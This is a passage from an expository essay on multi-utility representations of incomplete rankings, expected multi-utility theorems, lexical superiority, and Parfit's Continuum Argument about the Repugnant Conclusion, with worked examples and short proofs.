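The functions in the set need not be one-way. A life with scores of 10 and 41 is better than A, which has 10 and 40, but both have the same security score, so someone who maximised security alone might choose A when a better life was available. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) describes a remedy, which is to add α times some one-way function to every function in the set, and to do this for every positive α. Here we could use s + α(s + c) and c + α(s + c). Any single value of α would rule out some trade-offs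 and so close some gaps, so the new set has to include values as close to zero as we like, which makes it infinite. The remedy is not always available, because some rankings have no multi-utility set in which every function is one-way, as *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) notes.

### How many functions a ranking needs

Evren and Ok found the conditions weak except when the set has to be finite. Ok had given a sufficient condition for that case in 2002. As Bosi and colleagues state it, a ranking has a finite multi-utility set if it meets some mild continuity assumptions and is what Ok called near-complete, meaning that any infinite collection of outcomes contains at least two that are ranked against each other. The condition is not necessary, however. The lives with scores of (10, 40), (11, 39), (12, 38) and so on are all unranked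 against each other, and there are infinitely many of them if we include every fraction in between, but s and c still represent the ranking.

*Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) shows exactly when finitely many functions are enough. For a countable set of outcomes without ties, they are enough if and only if the ranking consists of the comparisons shared by every member of some finite collection of complete rankings. For larger sets, Candeal adds a further condition. The smallest number of complete rankings that will do is the ranking's dimension, an idea Dushnik and Miller introduced in 1941. Candeal's earlier paper, *A characterization of two-agent Pareto representable orderings* (2023), deals with rankings that need only two functions, such as our ranking of the four lives.

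Every ranking of finitely many outcomes has a finite multi-utility set, but two functions may not be enough. Candeal gives an example with six outcomes, which is easier to follow if we think of them as presents. Three of the presents are single items and the other three are parcels of two items. A parcel is better than either of the items in it, and all other pairs are gaps. Candeal's three functions are:

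| Present | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Scarf | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ticket | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Book and scarf | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Book and ticket | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Scarf and ticket | 2 | 5 | 5 |

There is a gap between the book and the parcel without the book, so some function must give the book a higher number than that parcel. Here u₁ gives the book 3 and the parcel 2. Similarly, u₃ puts the scarf above the parcel without the scarf, and u₂ puts the ticket above the parcel without the ticket.

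No function could do two of these jobs at once. Suppose that u put the book above the parcel without the book, and the scarf above the parcel without the scarf. Since a parcel never has a lower number than an item in it, we would have

u(book) > u(scarf and ticket) ≥ u(scarf) > u(book and ticket) ≥ u(book),

which is impossible. The same argument works for the other two combinations, so the ranking needs at least three functions. If there were ten items, and ten parcels that each left out one of them, it would need at least ten. With infinitely many items no finite set would be enough, and this is in effect Candeal's example of a countable ranking that has an infinite multi-utility set but no finite one.

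We can use the functions without listing them. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) shows that if there are finitely many outcomes, finitely many inequalities describe all the utility functions compatible with the ranking. For the four lives, the two inequalities are u(A+) ≥ u(A) and u(B+) ≥ u(B). To check whether A+ is at least as good as B, a computer can search for a function that satisfies both inequalities and gives B a higher number than A+. Standard software can do this search, which is a linear programming problem. Such a function exists here, so A+ is not at least as good as B.

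### Lotteries

The same idea extends to choices under risk. In an expected multi-utility representation, a lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every function u in the set, where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under u.

Cubing the scores doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, but it can change the ranking of lotteries. We therefore have to choose the functions more carefully when chance is involved. Compare a life that is certain to score 30 on both counts with an even chance of 10 on both or 40 on both. The lottery's expected score is 25 on each count, so the certain life is better on the original functions. If we use cubes, the lottery's expected value is (1,000 + 64,000)/2 = 32,500 on each count, against 27,000 for the certain life, so the lottery is better.

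The central result is by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They assume that the possible prizes form what mathematicians call a compact metric space. Any finite list of prizes is one, and so are all the amounts of money from zero to a million pounds. A relation between lotteries then has an expected multi-utility representation with continuous functions if and only if it satisfies three axioms:

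1. **Preorder.** The relation is transitive, and every lottery is at least as good as itself.
2. **Independence.** For any lotteries p, q and r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.
3. **Continuity.** If each lottery in a sequence p₁, p₂, … is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in q₁, q₂, …, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p is at least as good as q.

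Independence is the most important axiom here. McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people's preferences satisfy it for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. It is more plausible for lotteries, though some philosophers reject it when the ranking has gaps, because it can make a lottery better than a guaranteed outcome even when none of the lottery's prizes is better than that outcome.

When there are finitely many outcomes, one can see why the theorem is true by thinking of a lottery as a list of probabilities:

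1. The difference p − q lists the changes in probability that lead from q to p. Call the change acceptable if p is at least as good as q. By Independence, a change that is acceptable from one starting point is acceptable from any other, and making it larger or smaller does not matter.
2. If the changes from q to p and from q′ to p′ are both acceptable, an even mixture of p and p′ is at least as good as an even mixture of q and p′, which is at least as good as an even mixture of q and q′. So combining acceptable changes gives another acceptable change, and together they form a convex cone.
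3. Continuity makes the cone closed. A closed convex cone is always the region where some collection of half-spaces overlap.
4. Each half-space corresponds to a list of numbers, one for each outcome. A change lies in the half-space if multiplying each change in probability by the number for that outcome, and adding up the results, gives at least zero. That is the same as saying that p has at least as much expected utility as q, with those numbers as the utilities. The lists of numbers are the functions in the set.

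Different sets of functions can represent the same ranking of lotteries. Two sets do so exactly when they generate the same functions by multiplying by positive numbers, adding functions together, adding constants and taking limits. For a set with one member, this reduces to the familiar result that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are unique except for their zero point and unit. In our example, adding s + c to the set {s, c} would not change the ranking.

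We could not replace s and c with 2s + c and s + 2c, which limit how much more one score can count than the other, without changing the ranking of lotteries. On these two functions A gets 60 and 90, A+ gets 63 and 93, B gets 90 and 60, and B+ gets 93 and 63, so the ranking of the four lives stays the same. But a lottery with a 95% chance of A+ and a 5% chance of B has expected scores of 12.45 for security and 39.45 for creative satisfaction. On the original functions there is a gap between this lottery and A, which scores 10 and 40. On the new functions the lottery gets 64.35 and 91.35, so it is better than A. We can therefore learn from someone's ranking of lotteries how far they think the weights may reasonably vary, even if we can't learn this from their ranking of the lives.

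Someone whose ranking has gaps can still use a single function to choose. Gorno and Monteiro report that every ranking covered by the theorem has a continuous utility function whose expectation is one-way. If the available lotteries are all the mixtures of some finite list, every maximal lottery also maximises the expectation of some such function. Aumann stated a version of this in 1962 that turned out to be false, and he corrected it in 1964 with a stronger continuity axiom. The balanced life C is not a counterexample, because an even chance of A or B has expected scores of 25 and 25, so C is not maximal if that lottery is available and Independence holds.

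If every function in the set were one-way, maximising any of them would be safe. Evren's *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (2012) characterises the rankings that have a compact set of such functions, though his sets represent rankings in a different sense. According to McCarthy and colleagues, his main continuity axiom is hard to combine with theirs. A ranking that satisfies Independence and both continuity axioms either has no gaps or ranks no lottery above another.

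### Infinitely many outcomes

Dubra and colleagues left open whether their theorem would still hold with a weaker continuity axiom, or for lotteries with only finitely many possible prizes drawn from an arbitrary set. McCarthy and colleagues answer part of this in a more general setting. They replace lotteries with mixture spaces, whose members combine in proportions as lotteries do. Mixture spaces also cover some models of imprecise probability. Under their continuity axiom, if every mixture of x and y that contains some x is better than z, then y is at least as good as z.

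Any ranking with an expected multi-utility representation satisfies this axiom and Independence. The converse holds if the mixture space has countable dimension, as it does for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes from a countable set, but fails in every mixture space of uncountable dimension. They recover the converse by adding an axiom they call countable domination. Roughly, one improvement dominates another if the other is at most finitely many times as large, and the axiom requires a countable list of improvements such that every other improvement is dominated by one on the list. This rules out rankings with too many different orders of magnitude of value. They do not know whether a stronger form of continuity would be enough by itself.

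*Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) shows that, for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes and a suitable continuity axiom, the expected multi-utility theorem holds if the set of outcomes is finite or countable and fails if it is uncountable. This is consistent with the result of Dubra and colleagues, whose continuity axiom is stronger because it treats lotteries over nearby prizes as close to each other. The difference hardly matters for anyone who could in principle list the outcomes one by one.

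Leonetti also considers giving up transitivity and continuity and keeping only Independence and the assumption that every lottery is at least as good as itself. A family of sets of functions can then represent the relation. Lottery p is at least as good as q if every set in the family contains a function that gives p at least as much expected utility as q. Someone who shares Temkin's doubts about transitivity could use this representation, although *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) describes a similar one for outcomes as demanding because it needs so much information.

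### What a set of functions leaves out

A multi-utility set separates ties from gaps, which a one-way function cannot do. But counting how many of its functions rank each option higher doesn't show how the options compare, because the count can change while the ranking stays the same. In the set {s, c}, one function ranks A higher and the other ranks B higher. If we add 2s + c, which gives A 60 and B 90, two of the three functions rank B higher, yet the new set represents exactly the same ranking of both lotteries and lives.

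The set also does not show why there is a gap. Rudloff and Ulus give the example of a committee whose members have different preferences. Leonetti suggests a person who is unsure about their own future tastes. In *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026), the ranking covers only the comparisons a person feels confident about. All of these lead to the same mathematics, and so do the different ways of making a vague word precise.

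Parity and incomparability are just as hard to tell apart. Suppose it is permissible to rank the four lives by security and also permissible to rank them by creative satisfaction. Then A and B are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense. If instead the only permissible ranking is the incomplete one we started with, A and B are incomparable. Both cases give the same ranking of the lives, with the same four gaps, and therefore the same multi-utility sets.

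To distinguish parity from incomparability, we have to allow incomplete rankings among the permissible ones. An incomplete ranking needs a set of functions to represent it, so the collection of permissible rankings becomes a set of sets. If A and B are on a par, the collection is {{s}, {c}}, where each inner set ranks the two lives but the inner sets disagree. If they are incomparable, it is {{s, c}}, where the two functions that disagree belong to the only permissible ranking. An ordinary multi-utility set is {s, c} in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether A and B are on a par or incomparable.

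## Putting lexical priority into numbers

Even a ranking with no gaps can also be hard to put into numbers. One good is lexically superior to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Parfit thinks that excellent lives are lexically superior to drab ones, which are worth living but contain very little that is good. He also thinks that each extra drab life makes the world better, and by no less than the one before. He combines this view with imprecision, but a precise version is easier to examine first. In its simplest form, the population with more excellent lives is better, and the number of drab lives matters only when two populations have the same number of excellent ones. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

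This ranking is complete, but Parfit argues that real numbers cannot represent it or any other lexical view. If each extra drab life adds at least as much value as the last, the number for their combined value can rise without limit. But on a lexical view, that number must always stay below the number for enough excellent lives. Parfit concludes that we should give up the numbers and keep the lexical view.

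### Continuous quantities

Parfit's claim is true of one important kind of lexical ranking. Suppose that outcomes contain an amount h of some higher good and an amount l of some lower good, where both amounts can be any real number. More of the higher good is always better, and the lower good only breaks ties. No utility function represents this ranking. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, credits the classical argument to Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954. The economist Mark Dean gives a short version in his lecture notes (Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*):

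1. Suppose that some utility function u represents the ranking. For every h, u(h, 2) > u(h, 1), because the first outcome has more of the lower good and just as much of the higher one. So every h has its own interval of numbers, from u(h, 1) to u(h, 2).
2. If h′ is greater than h, then u(h′, 1) > u(h, 2), so the interval for h′ lies wholly above the interval for h.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction. Since the intervals do not overlap, each h has a fraction that no other h shares.
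4. All the fractions can go in one endless list, but Cantor proved that the real numbers cannot. So there are not enough fractions, and u does not exist.

The proof uses only two amounts of the lower good but uncountably many of the higher good. Each amount of the higher good needs a separate interval, and the number line can fit only countably many intervals that don't overlap.

### Whole numbers of lives

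People come in whole numbers, so a ranking of populations can escape this proof. Give a population of m excellent and n drab lives the value m + n/(n + 1). The fraction rises with every drab life but never reaches 1, so drab lives can break ties but can't make up for one missing excellent life:

| Excellent lives | Drab lives | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.9 |
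| 2 | 0 | 2 |

This is an ordinary utility function, and it represents the lexical ranking exactly. A similar construction works whenever the higher good comes in only countably many amounts, even if there are infinitely many between any two of them, as there are with fractions. We can list the amounts, give the first an interval of length 1/2, the second one of length 1/4, and so on, and arrange the intervals in the order of the amounts. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) point out more generally in *Value Superiority* that a complete ranking with countably many levels of value always has a utility function, even if some goods are lexically superior to others. These functions don't need infinite values, so Parfit was wrong to say that real numbers cannot describe any lexical view.

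His argument does show something narrower. If the numbers are meant to measure how much value each life adds, no real-valued function can provide both lexical superiority and value that does not diminish, which Parfit wanted together. In the function above, the first drab life adds 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. No function that preserves lexical superiority could give every drab life the same positive number, since enough of them would then exceed the value of any population of excellent lives. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report a proof by the philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen that the numbers for the inferior good always have an upper limit.

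If the numbers are meant only to rank populations, the shrinking steps are harmless. They don't show that the third drab life matters less than the first, because cubing all the numbers would keep the same ranking while making the third life add more than the first. But one can also believe that the value really does shrink. Knutsson uses "lexicality" broadly, including for goods that are superior only because the value of the other good approaches a limit, but expects that Rabinowicz would use the word more narrowly. The two beliefs can lead to the same ranking of populations, but they lead to different choices when we have to take risks.

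### What goes wrong under risk

Suppose a world contains m excellent lives and no drab ones. A policy would add nine drab lives but carry a 1% chance of losing one excellent life. The function gives the world a value of m without the policy and an expected value of m + 0.9 − 0.01 = m + 0.89 with it, so someone who maximises expected value will adopt the policy, and would do so even if the chance of losing the excellent life were 89%.

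The natural way to extend a lexical view to lotteries is to compare the expected number of excellent lives first. The policy lowers this number by 0.01, so the view rules it out, however many drab lives it would add. The function also makes the decision depend on people the policy does not affect. If the world already had 99 drab lives, nine more would add less than 0.001, which is too little to justify the same 1% risk.

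We could make excellent lives count for more, for example with 1,000m + n/(n + 1). Maximising the expected value of this function rules out the policy at a 1% risk of losing an excellent life but favours it at a risk of one in ten thousand. Any utility function has the same problem when the risk is low enough. Suppose the nine drab lives add d to the value and losing an excellent life would then subtract c. Maximising expected value favours the policy whenever the probability of the loss is below d/c, which is above zero because d is positive and c is finite.

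The continuity axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory implies that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then some lottery between x and z, with a small enough chance of z, is better than y. For example, y could be the original world, x the world with nine drab lives added, and z the world with nine drab lives added and one excellent life lost. The lexical view violates the axiom because it holds that no lottery with a positive chance of z is better than y.

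Weakening the axiom a little does not help. McCarthy and colleagues point out that even a weak version, which Aumann preferred, rules out a lexical order of two continuous quantities. It requires that if every lottery with some chance of x, and otherwise y, is better than z, then z is not better than y. Let x be one excellent life, y an empty world and z one drab life. On the lexical view, any chance of the excellent life is better than the drab life for certain, but the drab life is better than the empty world, which violates the condition. Using a set of utility functions doesn't help either, because every ranking of lotteries with an expected multi-utility representation is continuous.

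If we reject continuity, drab lives will hardly ever affect a decision. When a one-in-a-trillion chance of an extra excellent life is better than a billion drab lives for certain, even a slight change in the expected number of excellent lives outweighs them, and almost any large policy makes such a change. Someone could avoid this by keeping the function and accepting that each extra drab life really does add less value. Parfit objects that we could not believe the same about lives full of suffering. If n such lives had a value of −n/(n + 1), the first would make the world worse by a half, and the thousandth by only about a millionth. He finds it implausible that suffering matters less when more people suffer, and equally implausible that value diminishes only for good lives.

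### Ordered vectors

The other option is to use more than one number for each life. Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* describes a view on which a life's wellbeing is a pair of whole numbers (h, l). The first entry counts higher goods, perhaps autonomy and meaning, and the second counts lower goods such as sensual pleasure. A population's value is the sum of its members' pairs, entry by entry. Of two populations, the one with the higher first entry is better, and the second entries matter only if the first entries are equal.

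If an excellent life is (1, 0) and a drab life is (0, 1), then m excellent and n drab lives have the value (m, n). Each drab life adds (0, 1), no matter how many there are already, but no number of them can make up for an excellent life. Parfit thought numbers could not express this combination. For lotteries, we average each entry separately. The risky policy then has the value (m − 0.01, 9), which is worse than (m, 0).

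We can also keep a single value for each outcome and change the number system. The real numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number. Rizza discusses utility functions whose values lack this property. If ω is an infinite number of a suitable kind, we can write the value of a population as mω + n, which contains the same information as the pair (m, n).

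Unlike many earlier attempts to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, such views keep both transitivity and what Thornley calls separability, which means that the comparison between two populations never depends on people who exist in both and are equally well off in each. The views can also allow gaps. For example, we could let the first entry decide the comparison only when the populations differ on it by more than 5, and otherwise count one population as at least as good as another only if it is at least as high on both entries. There is then a gap between (10, 0) and (7, 100), and raising the 100 by any amount doesn't remove it.

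### How many excellent lives are enough?

Parfit says that some number of excellent lives would be better than any number of drab ones. That number could be a million, so it does not obviously follow that a single excellent life would be enough. The philosopher James Griffin distinguished these two claims in the 1980s, and many authors now call the first weak superiority and the second strong superiority. With the pairs above, one excellent life is enough. This follows from the additivity of value, because Jensen (2008) showed in *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion* that weak superiority implies strong superiority wherever value is additive.

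Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, derives the collapse from a weaker assumption. If one group of lives is at least as good as another, then putting it in the other group's place within a larger population must give a population that is at least as good. The ranking must also be complete and transitive. Suppose that a million excellent lives are better than any number of drab lives, but one excellent life is not better than a thousand drab lives:

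1. By completeness, a thousand drab lives are at least as good as one excellent life.
2. Replace one of the million excellent lives with a thousand drab lives. By the assumption about replacement, the new population is at least as good as the old one.
3. Do the same with each of the other excellent lives. By transitivity, the resulting billion drab lives are at least as good as the million excellent lives, which contradicts the claim that a million excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones.

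Someone who accepts only weak superiority must therefore give up completeness or the assumption about replacement.

Parfit's view that value does not diminish does not by itself commit him to strong superiority. Jensen argued in 2020 that it does, but withdrew the proof in a 2022 correction, *Weak Superiority, Imprecise Equality and the Repugnant Conclusion*, because one step was mistaken. The replacement result requires each extra life of a given kind to add the same value. Value that never diminishes could instead increase. Suppose that each of the first 999,999 excellent lives is worth a thousand drab lives, and that the next one adds more than any number of drab lives could. A million excellent lives are then better than any number of drab ones, but a single excellent life is not.

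So Parfit can avoid strong superiority without accepting diminishing value, but Jensen thinks this leaves him with a more serious discontinuity than diminishing value would. It is hard to believe that one excellent life is worth a thousand drab lives and the next, which is just like it, is worth more than any number of them. If Parfit instead gives every excellent life the same value, he has to accept that one excellent life is better than any number of drab ones. That is much stronger than the claim he set out to defend, although some people may find it acceptable.

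### Thornley's dilemma about slight differences

So far there have been only two kinds of life, with nothing in between. Thornley considers a finite sequence of lives a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that leads from a wonderful life to one barely worth living. Each life differs from the one before only slightly, perhaps by one extra second of pain. He argues as follows:

1. Suppose that for every life in the sequence, any number of such lives is worse than some number of lives of the next kind. By transitivity, any number of wonderful lives is then worse than some number of lives barely worth living, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.
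2. To avoid this, the lexical view must imply that at some point in the sequence, some number of lives like aₖ is not worse than any number of lives like aₖ₊₁.
3. If one life like aₖ were worse than, say, a million like aₖ₊₁, then by separability two would be worse than two million, three would be worse than three million, and so on, which contradicts step 2. So even a single life like aₖ is not worse than any number of lives like aₖ₊₁.

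If the ranking is complete, one life like aₖ must therefore be better than any number of lives like aₖ₊₁, which contain one more second of pain. If the ranking has gaps, enough lives like aₖ₊₁ may be neither better nor worse than the single life, but no number of them is better. Someone who thinks that no number of mildly bad lives is worse than many awful ones faces a similar problem, because they must accept that, at some point, an extra second of pleasure makes the same kind of difference.

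Many defenders of lexical views reply that a small difference in what happens in a life can make a large difference to how good it is. In Thornley's pairs, the first entry has to fall to zero somewhere in the sequence, perhaps where a life stops being meaningful or autonomous. The location of this point may also be vague. Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz object that it is hard to believe any such point exists, even if its location is vague.

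The reply also doesn't easily explain why the last step matters so much. Meaning and autonomy seem to come in degrees. If a life like aₖ still has much autonomy, one more second of pain could hardly remove all of it. If the life has only a trace left, it is hard to see why that trace is worth more than any number of other lives.

Another reply is to accept gaps in the ranking. If we may choose any option that is not worse than another, we are free to create a large number of lives like aₖ₊₁ instead of one like aₖ. Thornley answers that familiar gaps behave differently. At the same salary, a job of 40 hours a week is worse than one of 39 hours and 59 minutes. Raising the salary for the longer week might make the two jobs unranked, and raising it further would make the longer week better. Adding more lives like aₖ₊₁ can also produce a gap, but it can never make them better than one life like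 aₖ, even though the two kinds of life are almost identical.

Giving up separability makes the steps between neighbours less drastic. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods, worth 5, 3 and 2, where each extra unit of a good adds half as much as the unit before. Any amount of the third good is worth less than 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4, so one unit of the first is better. But three units of the second are worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25, more than one unit of the first, and three units of the third are worth 3.5, more than one unit of the second. So no good is strongly superior to the next. The first good is still weakly superior to the second, because two units of the first are worth 7.5 and no amount of the second is worth more than 6. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that, if the ranking is complete and the first good in a sequence is weakly superior to the last, some good in the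 sequence must be weakly superior to the next. They suggest that this may be easier to accept once we stop thinking of superiority as an enormous difference in value. Parfit can't say this, because the example relies on diminishing value.

Thornley does not think his dilemma is a good reason to give up lexical views, since their rivals face a similar one. On the total view, any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. If we start with a long, turbulent life that is only just good overall and add pain one second at a time, it eventually becomes bad. This sequence has a last good life, and one such life is better than any number of lives with one more second of pain.

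The parallel holds only in part. On the total view, turning the last good life into the next life in the sequence is a tiny loss, and a slight benefit to someone else would make up for it. On the lexical view, no amount of lower goods, for any number of people, could make up for the loss of turning a life like aₖ into one like aₖ₊₁.

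## Parfit's imprecise lexical view and the Continuum Argument

Lexical views are hardest to defend when a long series of lives, each only slightly worse than the one before, connects excellent lives with drab ones. Parfit describes such a series in what he calls the Continuum Argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. It starts from a world A, in which many people all have excellent lives:

1. Take any world where everyone's life is equally worth living. Some much larger world would be better, although everyone in it would have a slightly worse life.
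2. So some world B, larger than A and with slightly worse lives, is better than A. Some world C is better than B in the same way, and so on down to Z, a vast world of lives barely worth living.
3. "Better than" is transitive, so Z is better than A.

Despite its name, the Continuum Argument usually uses a series with a finite number of steps, for instance from level 100 to level 99 and so on down to level 1.

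A life can be barely worth living because it is wonderful but extremely short, or because the bad in it nearly outweighs the good. Parfit mostly sets these cases aside and imagines drab lives, with nothing bad in them and very little that is good. People like us might still compose poems in such conditions and live fairly well, so he supposes that the inhabitants of Z are psychologically much simpler beings.

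The same reasoning leads to other conclusions that Parfit finds repugnant. A series of small steps connects human beings with the earliest sentient animals, so enough animals with pleasures like those of a lizard basking in the sun would be better than many people living the best human lives. Similarly, if it is always better for a person to live much longer at a slightly lower quality, then the best adult life is worse than some very long life with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops.

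### Parfit's answer

If the ranking of worlds is complete, we can reject the first premise only by claiming that some world in the series is at least as good as every larger world with slightly worse lives. Parfit finds this hard to believe. If the ranking has gaps, he can make the weaker claim that neighbouring worlds are at most imprecisely equal. The larger world is then not better than its smaller neighbour, but it need not be worse either.

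Parfit illustrates this with imaginary people who stop developing at a certain age. He allows that the best adult lives may not be lexically better than the best lives of people who stop developing at 12, which may not be lexically better than those of people who stop at 11, and so on down to age 1. When there are gaps, "not better than" need not be transitive, so he can still hold that adult lives are lexically better than those of babies who never develop. He also doesn't need a sharp point where the difference begins. He imagines zones of imprecisely equal worlds, with borders where it is indeterminate whether one world is better than another or imprecisely equal to it.

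Parfit thinks an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. He rejects the first premise on this ground, without claiming that it looks false. He also distrusts arguments in which we consider one small step at a time, because many harmful acts, such as those that overheat the atmosphere, seem trivial individually.

In one passage Parfit goes further and says that no gain in numbers outweighs a slight loss of quality. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, think his solution is essentially right but find this version too radical. It implies that if everyone with an excellent life lost one second of pleasure, adding millions of people with equally excellent lives could not make up for it. Parfit does not need this claim, because gaps at only some of the steps are enough to block the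 argument.

### A harder argument

Parfit's third argument, after the Continuum Argument and one other, replaces the first premise with two premises that are more difficult to reject. It compares three worlds, where N is some large number:

| World | People and their level of wellbeing |
|---|---|
| A | N people at 100 |
| Raised A Plus | N people at 101, and a million times as many at 95 |
| B | As many people as in Raised A Plus, all at 99 |

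The argument then runs as follows, with Parfit's labels:

- **(H)** Raised A Plus is better than A, because N of its people are better off than anyone in A and the others have lives that are not much worse.
- **(I)** B is better than Raised A Plus, because the same number of people have a greater total of wellbeing, shared more equally.
- **(J)** So B is better than A.

The same reasoning takes us from B to a larger world at level 98, and eventually to Z. Parfit accepts H and rejects I. The best lives are slightly worse in B than in Raised A Plus, so he claims that the two worlds are only imprecisely equal. (On page 126 he swaps the labels H and I. He then writes that I is not plausible in itself, where he apparently means his own reply, which he calls K.)

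Parfit admits that this reply "would not be in itself plausible". For each person who drops from 101 to 99, a million people rise from 95 to 99. He has a much better reply to his second argument, the Up Down Argument. There, the middle world has N people at level 200 and a million times as many at level 1, and everyone in the last world is at level 2. The move to the last world eliminates art, science, deep friendship and everything else that is best in life, so he can reasonably call it worse, whereas the drop from 101 to 99 involves no comparable loss.

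Parfit still thinks his reply is less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, which is enough by his standard. But the comparison between B and Raised A Plus seems clear on its own, and his only reason for changing our minds about it is that the argument would otherwise lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. People less sure than Parfit that this conclusion is false may reasonably accept the conclusion instead.

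### Why one gap is not enough

One gap in the series is enough to stop us from inferring that Z is better than A, because A and Z may then be unranked themselves. But Parfit wants to say that A is better than Z, and for that he needs at least two gaps. Toby Handfield proved this in 2014, and Chang gives a short version of the proof in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*. Suppose that A is better than Z, and that each world is better than the one before it, except for a gap between one world, P, and the next, Q.

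1. A chain of improvements leads from A to P, so P is better than A, unless P is A itself.
2. A chain of improvements leads from Q to Z, so Z is better than Q, unless Z is Q itself.
3. Since A is better than Z, it follows by transitivity that P is better than Q. But we supposed that there was a gap between them.

Two gaps in the sequence remove the contradiction. For example, a ranking of five worlds is transitive if 2 is better than 1, 4 is better than 3, both 1 and 2 are better than 5, and all other pairs are gaps. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 are improvements, the steps from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5 are gaps, and world 1 is better than world 5.

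### Populations that are almost better

Parfit does not explain why all the steps look like improvements if some of them are gaps. When people compare Bach's genius with Einstein's, they usually feel pulled both ways or neither way, and different people lean in different directions. But in the Continuum Argument, nearly everyone leans towards the larger population.

Hájek and Rabinowicz explain this by saying that gaps come in degrees. They measure how far the permissible preference rankings, which Rabinowicz had used to define parity, agree with each other. One thing is better than another if all the rankings put it higher, and almost better if nearly all of them do. For example, neither Einstein nor Bach may be close to being better than the other, while Einstein comes closer to being better than Chopin, and closer still to being better than Schumann. Since "almost better" is so close to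 "better", people easily mistake one for the other.

Suppose that populations 1 to 4 grow rapidly in size while their quality of life slowly declines, and that there are three permissible rankings:

| Position | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Worst | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Population 2 is above population 1 in rankings 1 and 2. Population 3 is above population 2 in rankings 1 and 3, and population 4 is above population 3 in rankings 2 and 3. Each population is therefore above the one before it in two of the three rankings, yet population 1 is above population 4 in all three. In Condorcet's voting paradox, majorities of voters prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. This example is a stronger version of the paradox because the final comparison is unanimous.

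Two out of three is not "nearly all", but the share rises as the series gets longer. For n populations, Hájek and Rabinowicz start with the ranking n − 1, n − 2, …, 1. They repeatedly move the top population to the bottom to make further rankings, until they have n − 1 in total, and then insert population n just below population 1 in each. Every population after the first now ranks above the one before it in the series in all but one of the rankings, a share of (n − 2)/(n − 1). With 101 populations, the share is 99%, yet the first population still ranks above the last in all 100 rankings.

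If the rankings have equal weight and no ties, no other set could give every step a higher share. A transitive ranking that puts population 1 above population n must put at least one population below its predecessor. There are n − 1 steps, so on average at least 1/(n − 1) of the rankings must go against each step. For the same reason, a finite series cannot work if the dissenting rankings have no weight. Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that dissenting rankings can have no weight when there are infinitely many rankings, and that "almost better" then becomes transitive and the paradox returns.

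The shares also depend on how we count the rankings. As with the functions in a multi-utility set, adding a ranking can change the count without changing which populations are better. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some rankings to have more weight than others, perhaps because they are more reasonable, but they choose the weights to fit our judgments about the populations. Such weights show that the judgments are consistent, but are less convincing as an explanation of them unless we have an independent reason to weight one ranking more than another.

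### Where each ranking puts the threshold

The three rankings make more sense if each has a threshold of quality, and no gain in numbers can make up for falling below it. Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine that the people in population 1 spend their lives listening to Bach, those in population 2 to Strauss, those in population 3 to the saxophonist Kenny G, and those in population 4 to the local army band. A life of listening to muzak is drab in all three rankings, but what counts as muzak varies. In ranking 1, only the army band counts. Ranking 2 adds Kenny G, and ranking 3 also adds Strauss. Within each ranking, the larger of two populations ranks higher unless the threshold lies between them.

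Complete rankings need such thresholds, as Thornley's dilemma showed. If enough extra people could make up for the loss at every step, some population of the last kind would rank above the first.

Each permissible ranking therefore contains the kind of sudden change that makes precise lexical views hard to accept. Hájek and Rabinowicz spread these changes over many steps, so no single step counts as the point where lives become lexically worse. Permissible rankings that have gaps themselves would not need thresholds. But we would have to explain those gaps, and if they come from indecision between several complete rankings, those complete rankings would again contain thresholds.

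On this model, if H holds on every permissible ranking, a ranking with its threshold between levels 99 and 100 must put Raised A Plus above B. Parfit's reply to his third argument therefore implies that it is reasonable to think a loss of two levels for N people matters more than a gain of four levels for a million times as many. This is no easier to believe than Parfit's own statement of the reply.

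Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) object in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* that degrees of incommensurability avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only "at great cost". One reason they give is that another sequential argument reaches the same conclusion from weaker and more compelling assumptions. Explaining why the Continuum Argument's steps are attractive does not by itself answer arguments that use different steps.

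### Gaps that never close

To block the Continuum Argument, some gaps must remain however large the next population becomes. Rabinowicz calls such gaps persistent. Suppose instead that there is a gap between a population at level 60 and a larger one at level 59, but an even larger population at level 59 would be better than the one at level 60. A defender of the argument could then use the even larger population, enlarge all the later ones to match, and continue down to level 1.

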